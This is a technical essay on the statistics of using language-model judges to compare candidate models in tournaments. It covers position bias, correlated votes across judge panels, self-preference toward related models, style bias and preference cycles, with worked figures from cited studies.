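Random inconsistency could explain a good part of the 31.4%. If judges go against their own majority 13.6% of the time, as Yagubyan's did, two verdicts on the same pair in the same order disagree up to 24% of the time. The long-text study ran its judges at temperature zero, which minimises random variation, so its high rates are harder to explain this way.

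The direction of the errors helps separate inconsistency from bias. When Ai and colleagues asked which version was better overall, GPT-5.4 picked the first version in 49% of its verdicts, excluding ties. It still failed the swap test on 13% to 23% of pairs, so its reversals favoured the two positions about equally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the first version only 36% to 37% of the time, which corresponds to a b of about −0.14. That bias is nearly as strong as the one in the example above, but it favours the second version. Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first.

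No two of these three studies used the same model version as a judge, either. Lukassen and colleagues gave the 2024 and 2026 judges the same pairs, so newer models account for at least part of the gap. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than GPT-4o, still often reversed their verdicts on long or nearly identical texts.

The effect of display order also depends on how close the two items are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. They used human ratings to measure the gap between the two texts in each pair. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after a swap for 96% of pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps, but 66% in the quarter with the narrowest. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 96% and 57%.

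A small bonus for whichever response comes first would explain the pattern, because it would change the verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. A low reversal rate on a mixed set of pairs is therefore weak evidence that order does not affect the verdict between two almost equal finalists.

Brocai and Becker argue, more reassuringly, that reversal rates make judges look worse than they are, since an error on a close pair does little damage to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdict on 78% of the school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Across the six judges and two tasks, only consistency on the pairs that were furthest apart clearly predicted ranking quality.

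Brocai and Becker's argument is convincing for ranking 200 texts but not for choosing a single model, since a ranking can be good overall and still have the wrong model on top. They themselves expect close pairs to matter more when people compare leading models of similar quality.

In the same experiment, the direction of the bias sometimes changed between tasks, so a correction based on one task may be in the wrong direction for another. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on the essays. Both Ministral models also switched direction, while Gemma-3-4B favoured the first text in both tasks. None of these studies compared responses for safety, so a developer would need to run a swap test on safety comparisons, preferably between the closest candidates.

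### Human raters

People in the advertising study showed almost no preference for either side. They saw the two versions side by side, in random order, and chose the left one in about 51% of judgements, excluding ties. This share varied between raters with a standard deviation of five or six percentage points. Chance alone could produce that much variation, since a typical rater saw about 49 pairs and may have answered the six questions about each pair similarly.

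This is weaker evidence than a swap test. It rules out a strong average preference for one side, but it doesn't rule out that individual raters would change their verdicts if the versions swapped places. GPT-5.4 had an equally balanced average and still contradicted itself often. Human raters may also behave differently with long conversations, where they must remember the first while reading the second.

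### What the remedies cost

The table uses the earlier example, with Δ = 0.10, b = 0.15 and 40 calls to the judge. The last row is for a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair in the same order, and whose reversals all favour the first response.

| How the developer uses 40 calls | Best candidate wins the match |
|---|---|
| 40 prompts, best candidate always second | 26% |
| 40 prompts, one coin toss sets the order for the whole match | 63% |
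| 40 prompts, a new coin toss for each | 90% |
| 40 prompts, 20 in each order | 91% |
| 20 prompts, each judged in both orders | 86% |

Randomising the display order requires no extra judgements, but the developer must draw a new order for every vote. If the order is drawn only once per match, the best candidate will almost certainly win when shown first and probably lose when shown second. Splitting the prompts evenly between the two orders works slightly better than choosing at random, and it requires no extra judgements either.

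**Judging both orders** doubles the number of calls per prompt but makes the bias affect both candidates equally on every prompt. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the typed decision models' probabilities over the two orders, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. If new prompts are easy to add, it is usually better to use the second call on a new prompt. The extra 20 prompts in the table raise the success rate from 86% to 91%. Judging both orders makes more sense when each response takes a lot of time or compute to produce, as in a long simulated conversation, or when the developer wants to measure the bias.

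Judging every pair in both orders does not remove the judge's own bias. Chen and colleagues did this with the conversations in the *PSYCHEPASS* counselling tournament, and the first position still won 56.8% of contests to 37.5% for the second. They considered such results unreliable. However, each counsellor had appeared first equally often, so the bias largely cancelled in the totals. The bias mainly reduced the information they got, because many pairs of verdicts contradicted each other. They then cut the conversations into stages and showed the stages alternately, switching which counsellor came first, which brought the split to 47.4% against 46.0%. This method suits long conversations but can't be used for single short responses.

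**Counting reversals as ties** gives each candidate half a win, so the totals are the same as from averaging the two orders, but it can produce many ties. If GPT-5.2's reversal rate on clinical reviews applied, 56% of pairs would be ties, and a match would need more than twice as many prompts, assuming the remaining verdicts split as before. Guan and Du settled such contradictions at random, which adds noise but no information.

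A tie of this kind can also mean either that the responses are equally good or that the judge couldn't see past their order. Letting the judge declare a tie helps. If forced choices split 60 to 40, one model's responses may be better on 60% of prompts and worse on 40%, or better on 20% and equal on the other 80%, where the judge guesses evenly. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves formally that forced choices can't distinguish these cases.

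**Modelling the bias** means estimating it along with the candidates' strengths. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i appears first, or sᵢ − sⱼ − b if it appears second.

Here s is a candidate's strength, and b is measured in log-odds instead of probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that verdicts on a pair in both orders are necessary and sufficient to separate the preference from the bias. The preference is the average of the two log-odds, and the bias is half their difference.

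Cai and colleagues show that a developer doesn't need to present each pair in both orders if the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and the judge favours whichever comes first in 65% of judgements. A always appears before B and C, and B before C. A then beats B 65% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those two rates, a Bradley–Terry model without a term for position bias would predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. A actually wins 65%, and a model that includes the term attributes the shortfall to order.

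This method adds no calls, but it assumes that the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, that alone could produce the same shortfall. The method also assumes that each judge has one constant bias, but GPT-5.4-mini's bias changed direction between two tasks, so a developer should at least estimate the bias separately for each kind of prompt.

Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges on three collections of human preferences. When only 5% of comparisons used the opposite display order, a statistical model that ignored order predicted human votes much worse than before, while the predictions of a model with an order term stayed stable.

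They also point out that averaging the two orders isn't the same as modelling the bias. With the 65% judge above, a candidate that would win 60% of judgements without the bias wins about 74% when shown first and 45% when shown second. The average is 59%, so the candidate stays ahead by a slightly smaller margin. This hardly matters for choosing a winner, but it slightly distorts strengths estimated from the averages.

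### Knockouts

A knockout is most vulnerable to display-order bias in its late rounds. The remaining candidates are usually close, so the bias b is more likely to exceed the gap Δ between them, and a candidate that loses because of its display position can't re-enter.

Suppose the developer from the previous section runs an eight-candidate knockout with 40 votes per match, and tosses a coin before each match to set the display order for all its votes. The best candidate wins each match 63% of the time and the tournament about 25% of the time, compared with 72% for the tournament without bias. With 600 votes per match, its chance of winning the tournament falls to about 13%, because each match now depends almost entirely on the coin. Splitting the votes in each match evenly between the two orders restores the original success rate without requiring extra votes.

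Software can introduce the same error without a coin flip, for example if a script always puts the lower-numbered candidate first. The method in which one champion meets challengers one at a time is especially vulnerable. If the champion always appears first and b is 0.15, a challenger that is better by 0.10 wins only 45% of judgements, so a longer match won't help it take over.

The model of Cai and colleagues can't measure position bias in a knockout that shows each pair in only one order. The matches in a knockout form no loops, since two candidates that have met are never also linked through a chain of other opponents. Some set of strengths can therefore always explain the results without any position bias. If the bias is the same in every match, showing a single match in both orders is enough to make it measurable.

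### Round robins

In a round robin, an additive bias largely cancels in the totals even if each pair appears in only one order. The developer can arrange eight candidates in a circle and show each one first against the next three and second against the previous three. Only the four pairs of opposite candidates remain, and one candidate in each must go first, so every candidate appears first in three or four of its seven matches. With 10 votes per match and b = 0.15, the best candidate's average chance of winning stays close to the 65% calculated without bias.

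The bias doesn't cancel completely. Being shown first instead of second in one extra match can separate two candidates' average win rates by 2b/7, or about 4.3 percentage points. In the earlier example where the better candidate always wins 60% of judgements, the top two differ by only 2.9 points, so the schedule could reverse their ranking. The bias also cancels less if it acts on log-odds. A bias that shifts a 50% win probability by 15 points shifts a 90% one by only 4 to 7 points, so appearing first against weak opponents doesn't make up for appearing second against a close rival.

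Counting matches won instead of judgements won removes much of the protection, because display order can decide each close match. It can also make three equal candidates appear to beat one another in a cycle. The theorems' rule of picking the candidate with the best worst result has the same weakness, since it relies on individual matches. Splitting every match evenly between the two orders avoids these problems and requires no extra votes. The same applies to a Swiss tournament, whose later rounds also pair close candidates.

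A difference between the formats remains after this correction. Judges are least consistent on close pairs, so in a knockout final many votes may cancel out, leaving few that distinguish the candidates. A round robin also includes matches against weaker opponents, where the same judge is more consistent. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 9% of the closest school-text pairs but on 46% of those with the widest gap, and it still produced a reasonable ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matches against weaker opponents can therefore help separate two finalists that the judge can't separate directly.

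## Experiments on judges: how many independent votes does a panel give?

A developer can largely cancel position bias by showing each candidate first half the time. Other errors are harder to remove, and judges often share them. When nine judges misread the same response in the same way, their votes provide little more evidence than a single vote.

### The formula for effective votes

Suppose a match has k votes, each with variance v, and the errors of any two votes have correlation ρ. The average vote then has variance

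(v/k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all k votes together count as one. For values in between, m rises towards 1/ρ as the developer adds votes. With ρ = 0.1, 10 votes count as 5.3 independent votes and 40 count as 8.2, and the limit is 10.

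Two judges that each err on 30% of pairs would both be wrong on 9% of pairs if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, both are wrong on about 17%.

### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tasks were language inference, drawn from three datasets. In two, the judge labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In the third, it picks the better of two hypotheses. Each question already had answers from 100 people, and the most common counted as correct. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known.

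Kohli estimated how accurate an independent panel would be by simulating judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, at three levels of question difficulty, but drawing each judge's vote separately.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
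| AlphaNLI (two hypotheses) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (two responses) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other datasets, but a developer would need correct answers to know which judge was best.

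All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their votes had been independent, that error rate would have been about 0.02%.

Changing the wording of the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Five judges gave 90% as many effective votes as all nine. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of its errors, closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges.

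For people, Kohli estimated between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison used ten human labels per question but only nine model votes, which slightly favours people. A bigger problem is that the human majority defines the correct answer, so a misunderstanding that most people share counts as correct. We think the comparison probably overstates the advantage of human panels, though it's hard to say by how much.

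### Panels on safety data

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to a developer's situation than Kohli's work, in which no dataset compared models for safety. One of its datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences made for safety training. Its ten judges were five small open-weight models, each run with two kinds of prompt. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the ten judges were worth 2.9 independent votes.

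Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet the correlation between their errors on 300 of these pairs was 0.60, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent votes. The judges individually agreed with the reference preference on an average of 71% of pairs, and their majority vote agreed on 68%, counting any ties as errors.

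Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independence. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was worth 3.1 independent votes on the safety data, and its majority was right on 71% of pairs. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was worth 3.8 votes and the three leading models only 1.4, but the majority of the three leading models was right more often (93.3% against 91.5%). As Hossain and colleagues point out, the effective number of votes measures the precision of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority is right.

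Other results are also a reason not to read too much into it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, found that a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth about 2.6 independent votes, close to Kohli's figure, but the panel still did better than every one of its members.

In a tournament, the most immediate danger is that a match ends too early. Hossain and colleagues took sets of 100 response pairs from one part of RewardBench, had all ten small judges vote on each pair, and tested whether the preferred responses won significantly more often than the rejected ones. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. The stopping rules in the theorems assume independent votes, so they have the same weakness. In an earlier example, a match ended when one candidate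 led by eight votes, a lead that nine judges who agree could produce on the first prompt. The developer should combine the panel's votes on each prompt into one result before applying such a rule.

### Four sources of error

Whether more votes help depends on why the judges err. We find it useful to separate four sources.

Fresh noise changes each time the judge sees the same two responses. It caused the inconsistent verdicts in Yagubyan's repeated comparisons.

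A judge repeats an error tied to a prompt whenever it sees the same prompt and responses. For example, it may fail to recognise a coded request for a weapon and prefer the model that answered it.

A pair-specific error persists across prompts, but only when the judge compares two particular candidates. For example, a judge might rate B's short refusals as evasive when comparing them with A's long ones, but not when comparing them with C's refusals.

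An error tied to a candidate follows it into every match. If the judge likes A's reassuring tone, A gains against everyone.

| Source of error | Same judge again | New prompts | More opponents | Different judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | averages out | averages out | averages out | averages out |
| Tied to a prompt | stays | averages out | averages out if they bring new prompts | shrinks if judges differ |
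| Tied to a pair | stays | stays | averages out | shrinks if judges differ |
| Tied to a candidate | stays | stays | stays | shrinks if judges differ |

The same reasoning fits in one formula. Suppose a candidate meets M opponents on P new prompts each, and the judge gives R verdicts per prompt. The variance of the error in its average win rate is roughly

σ²(candidate) + σ²(pair)/M + σ²(prompt)/(MP) + σ²(fresh)/(MPR).

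More repeats reduce only the last term, and new prompts reduce the last two. More opponents reduce every term except the first. In a round robin of eight, each candidate faces seven opponents (M = 7), while each knockout decision rests on a single opponent (M = 1). More judgements from the same judge don't reduce the first term, so an error tied to a candidate can lead both formats to pick the wrong model.

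The formula also helps the developer decide how to allocate a fixed number of calls. With 36 calls, nine judges could each vote on the same four prompts. At Kohli's correlation, those 36 votes are worth about nine independent ones. Giving each of 36 prompts to a single judge avoids that loss, because no two votes concern the same responses. Dividing those prompts among the nine judges, four each, also keeps the panel's variety of preferences. This assumes that new responses take little compute to generate and that the nine judges are about equally good.

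### The two formats with correlated votes

An earlier calculation gave each format 280 independent judgements to find the best of eight candidates, and the knockout succeeded more often.

We repeated the comparison with a correlation of 0.1 between votes in the same match and no correlation between matches. The 40 votes in a knockout match are then worth 8.2 independent votes. By a normal approximation, the best candidate's chance of winning a match falls from 90% to about 72%, and its chance of winning three in a row is about 37%. The 10 votes in a round-robin match are worth 5.3 independent votes, which lowers the round-robin's success rate to about 49%.

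| Votes | Knockout, 40 per match | Round robin, 10 per match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72% | 65% |
| Correlation of 0.1 within a match, all from errors tied to pairs | 37% | 49% |
| Correlation of 0.1 within a match, all from errors tied to candidates | 33% | 33% |

The ranking of the two formats reverses because the knockout's extra votes per match add little information. A knockout match has four times as many votes as a round-robin match but gives only about one and a half times as much information. The best candidate gets about 37 effective votes over seven matches in the round robin, compared with at most 24 over three matches in the knockout.

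At a correlation of only 0.02, the round robin is already slightly ahead, with a success rate of about 60% compared with 58% for the knockout. At a correlation of 0.1, the knockout's success rate can't rise above about 40% however many votes each match gets, while the round robin can still reach 65%.

The reversal depends on the assumption that matches are independent. Shared errors are tied to pairs, so bad luck against one opponent doesn't make bad luck against the next more likely. The last row of the table drops this assumption by giving each candidate a random bonus or penalty for its style, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, that stays the same in every match. Two votes in the same match still have a correlation of 0.1, but the round robin loses its advantage. With unlimited votes, both formats would pick the candidate that looks best to the judge, which is the right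 one only about 36% of the time.

We chose the correlation of 0.1 for illustration. Kohli's 0.39 describes different judges voting on the same question, so it doesn't measure how strongly errors on different prompts are related. Measuring that is difficult because an error that persists across prompts affects the votes exactly as a real preference would. To distinguish the two, the developer needs trusted verdicts on some of the same responses. If those verdicts show that the errors mostly come from prompts, new prompts make the votes nearly independent and the knockout regains its advantage.

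### When asking again changes nothing

In the extreme case, a judge gives the same answer however often the developer repeats the question. Addanki, Galhotra and Saha call this persistent noise in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021). In their model, each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, and the answer never changes. In the formula, ρ is then 1, so any number of repeats counts as one vote.

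No procedure can then reliably find the best candidate, because only a direct comparison separates the top two, as in the 1994 model, and repeating a wrong comparison gives the same wrong answer. Addanki and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee. With on the order of n·log²(n/δ) comparisons, their algorithm returns a candidate whose rank is at most on the order of log²(n/δ). Leaving out the constant, this bound is about 98th of 1,000 candidates for δ = 0.05. For eight candidates, it is 26, so the guarantee doesn't rule out even the worst candidate.

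We calculated how often each format picks the best of eight candidates if repeating a comparison never changes its verdict and verdicts involving the best candidate are right 60% of the time. A knockout picks the best candidate 22% of the time using seven verdicts, and a round robin about 25% of the time using 28, so the extra verdicts help little. A random choice would pick the best candidate 12.5% of the time.

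Some judges come close to this on a single pair of responses, as most of the typed decision models did in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues. A developer comparing models can avoid the error by using a new prompt, unless the judge repeats it across prompts for that pair of models or for one of them.

### Changing the judge

Errors tied to a candidate would lead different judges to rank the candidates differently, and a preregistered experiment found that they did. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine models, each with a vote from the user who wrote the prompt. Five judge models from three companies judged every contest in both display orders. Han and Kim had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual users' votes but rank the models much as people did.

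The first half of the prediction held. The judges agreed little with the users on single contests, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22. The second half did not hold, because the judges varied widely in how many of the 36 pairs formed by the nine models they ranked in the opposite order from the users.

| Judge | Pairs ranked opposite to the users, of 36 | Clear human preferences not recovered, of 23 |
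|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 16 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs where one model won at least 60% of the human votes. Han and Kim checked whether samples of 25, 50 or up to 100 verdicts reliably gave the same winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human voting often needed more. The other three judges still failed on a quarter or more of the pairs with the largest samples, because their verdicts were split almost evenly or favoured the wrong model. A developer's choice of judge may therefore matter more than the number of verdicts or the tournament format.

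Adding a second judge helped filter out a bad judge's errors. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree left 8 conclusions, 7 of them right, and 15 pairs with no conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help, because both were wrong about the same pair.

These figures measure agreement with Arena users' preferences, which isn't the same as accuracy and has little to do with safety. The two larger Claude models agreed with users less than Haiku did, perhaps because they gave more weight to correctness than to presentation, but the experiment doesn't test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its poor result. The study shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the judge, even when each judge gives thousands of verdicts, with the answers shown in both orders.

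Han and Kim reported similar problems in "Self-preference of AI judges", a post published on 30 September 2026 by the team that runs Chatbot Arena. Twelve models judged 1,460 English contests from 2026, and most favoured their own responses and those of related models. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter had picked it only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from noise in the human votes, since each contest had only one voter.

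### Judges that favour related models

Self-preference is an error tied to a candidate, and in a simple comparison, quality can easily look like bias. If Qwen judges give Qwen responses high marks, the responses may just be good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Models from four open-weight families judged one another's responses 9,312 times, to test whether a family received more support from its own judge than from the other three.

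Judges from all four families favoured models from their own family. The average advantage was 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The corrected advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, although a simpler method, which compares the marks one judge gives to different families, had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased. An advantage of this size can reverse a match whose true margin is 0.05. Changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represents all families equally.

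Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. On average, judges gave each token in a related model's text about twice the probability they gave each token in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect fell by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

Judges don't always favour models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no measurable preference of this kind in a test on answers from three models, after adjusting for human ratings of the same answers. In Han and Kim's experiment, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured models from their own company, but Haiku marked them down, and Luna's strongest preference was for Anthropic's models.

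This bias is less of a concern for a developer choosing among eight fine-tuned versions of one model, because all eight belong to the same family. It could still matter if one version was trained on text written by the judge or a closely related model, since that version's answers might then resemble the judge's own more than the others' do.

### Quality and taste in the same votes

The previous section described how a statistical model can estimate position bias and remove it. It's natural to try the same with a judge's taste for long or polished responses, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't support this correction. They start from a Bradley–Terry model with two extra terms:

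log-odds that a beats b = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ.

Here θ is an item's quality, x is a feature of its style (such as elaborateness), c is the judge's taste for that feature, and κ is the advantage of appearing first. For any number d, adding d·x to each item's quality and subtracting d from c leaves every win probability the same, because the two changes cancel.

For example, suppose a judge picks elaborate responses from A over plain ones from B 60% of the time. A may be safer, with style having no effect on the judge. The two may be equally safe, with the whole lead due to style, or B may be safer, with the judge's bias toward elaborate responses outweighing the difference. All three explanations predict the same 60%, and comparisons with other candidates don't separate them either, because A's safety and style both affect every comparison it is in. Position bias can be separated from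 safety because the developer can show A second as well as first.

More data doesn't help determine c. Xu and colleagues fitted the model to 48 sets of real verdicts, and every possible value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The correction in any corrected score therefore comes from an assumption, usually that style and quality are unrelated.

Sometimes that assumption works well. The researchers built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them at random. Llama-3.1-8B, judging these answers, recovered half of the true top five without the correction and 82% with it. Four other cheap judges also improved substantially, while leading models gained nothing because they had little bias to remove. But when better answers were also more elaborate, the correction removed real differences in quality. In simulations, it began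 to do harm when the correlation between style and quality exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. Safer models may well write differently, for instance by explaining their refusals at greater length, so a developer shouldn't assume that the correlation is low.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways out:

- **Trusted labels.** The developer obtains reliable verdicts on a small sample and applies the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten trusted items, this check never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 decisions, although the researchers can only rule out an error rate above about 6%.
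- **Paired versions.** The developer shows the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate form. Quality stays fixed while style changes, so the difference in verdicts measures the judge's taste directly.

Their proof assumes each item has one fixed style. A model's responses vary in length from prompt to prompt, and the developer can learn something more about the judge's taste from that variation, but only by assuming that the model's longer responses aren't also its safer ones. Paired versions avoid that assumption, but whoever writes the plain version has to decide what counts as style. This is difficult in safety comparisons because a warning or an offer of help may look like elaboration and still be part of what makes a response safe.

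## Recorded preferences between real models: cycles and overall winners

If a judge's errors differ from pair to pair, its preferences can form a cycle. The winner of a knockout may then depend on the draw, as in the earlier example with four candidates. This is a bigger concern for a developer if comparisons of real models often produce cycles, and if the best candidates are in them.

### Cycles on one prompt and cycles in win rates

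A judge's preferences form a cycle on a single prompt if the judge prefers model A's response to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. They form a cycle in win rates if, over many prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in more than half of judgements. Only a cycle in win rates affects which model is likely to win a long match, and either kind can occur without the other.

Cycles on single prompts tend to disappear when results are added up across prompts. If 3% of prompts produce a cycle, and A beats B and B beats C on most of the rest, the three models still have a clear order.

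Consistent rankings can form a cycle when they are pooled. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with three types of annotator, each with a consistent ranking. Pooling judgements across prompts can have the same effect. Suppose a judge ranks three models A > B > C on questions about weapons, B > C > A on questions about self-harm, and C > A > B on questions about privacy. If each topic supplies a third of the prompts, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 67% of judgements, even though the judge's ranking is consistent on every prompt.

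Collecting more votes only confirms a cycle like this, which persists as long as every topic makes up less than half of the prompts. If most of the prompts concerned weapons, A would beat both other models, so the developer has to decide how much each topic should count.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam for language models. It compared each pair of models by a vote among three of six metrics, which included accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 subjects, at least one trio of metrics produced a cycle. Because the search covered every trio, this is evidence that such cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show what share of models they involve.

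### Counting cycles and allowing for chance

A circular triad is a set of three candidates in which each beats one of the others. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a formula for the number of circular triads in a round robin, from a line of work that began with Kendall and Smith in 1940. If candidate i wins sᵢ of its matches, the number is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

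The first term counts all sets of three candidates. The second term counts the sets without a cycle, because each of those has exactly one candidate that beats both of the others.

Eight candidates form 56 sets of three, of which at most 20 can be circular. If a judge guesses at random, each set has a one in four chance of being circular, because its three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles. Random guessing therefore produces 14 circular sets on average.

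The win totals show where a cycle is, which the number of circular triads alone does not. If the eight candidates win 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 matches, there is one circular triad, made up of the three candidates just below the one that beat everyone. Totals of 6, 6, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 also mean one circular triad, but it is made up of the top three candidates, so there is no Condorcet winner.

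Either pattern can arise by chance. Suppose A beats B in 51% of judgements, B beats C in 51% and A beats C in 52%. We calculate that with 150 judgements per match, the results would form a cycle about 22% of the time, almost as often as coin tosses would. With 15,000 per match, the probability is close to zero. A developer who finds a cycle among three close candidates can repeat the three matches on new prompts. In this example, a cycle in the same direction would recur only about 11% of the time.

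Chance cycles are most common among neighbours in the ranking. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths. Three candidates form a cycle only if the worst beats the best or both of the other pairs produce upsets, and upsets become rarer as the gap between two candidates grows. If each candidate beats the next in 60% of judgements, one judgement per pair produces a cycle among three neighbours 22% of the time, compared with 10% for the first, fourth and seventh of eight candidates. As the pool grows, most sets of three contain candidates that are far apart, so the share of sets that form cycles falls towards zero.

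### Twenty models and two older judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair of responses twice in each order. The researchers averaged the results and treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

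The table shows, for four sets of three models, how often the verdicts on an instruction fit no ranking, even one with ties. It also shows the rates without the rule for ties, when only true cycles count.

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, any inconsistency | GPT-4-Turbo, true cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, any inconsistency | GPT-3.5-Turbo, true cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
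| One ahead, two similar | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two similar, one behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The higher figures, 4% to 8% for the stronger judge and over 20% for the weaker one, count cycles but also include results in which A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. A judge that overlooks small differences would produce this pattern from three responses of steadily declining quality. True cycles occurred on fewer than 3% of instructions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

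Ties also explain most of the gap between the judges. On more than 96% of instructions, display order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, and averaging two opposite verdicts gives a near-tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced true cycles about as rarely as GPT-4-Turbo did. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, kept its cycle rate low. A low cycle rate is therefore not evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer response would never produce a cycle.

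GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were most inconsistent when all three models were similar. That set produced 23 true cycles, and display order had changed at least one of the three verdicts in 22 of them. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias isn't the only cause and that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. They may be right, but the only support in this set is one cycle among the 217 instructions where display order made no difference.

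Asking the judge to reason step by step made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of true cycles from 23 to 47. When the judge could also declare ties, the number rose to 92. Giving it a checklist of criteria left the number at 23.

None of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models formed a cycle in overall win rates. When the researchers instead used only one verdict per instruction, in a random order, a cycle appeared. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

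### Rankings that depend on the opponent

Even without a cycle, the ranking depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept the same place between any two rankings.

This happens whenever win rates don't fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, so the gap between them depends on the opponent. Small random errors can also reorder models that are nearly tied.

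Xu and colleagues then ran a full round robin, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the results and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Kendall's correlation, in the last column, is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways.

| Method | Spearman's correlation | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
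| One baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

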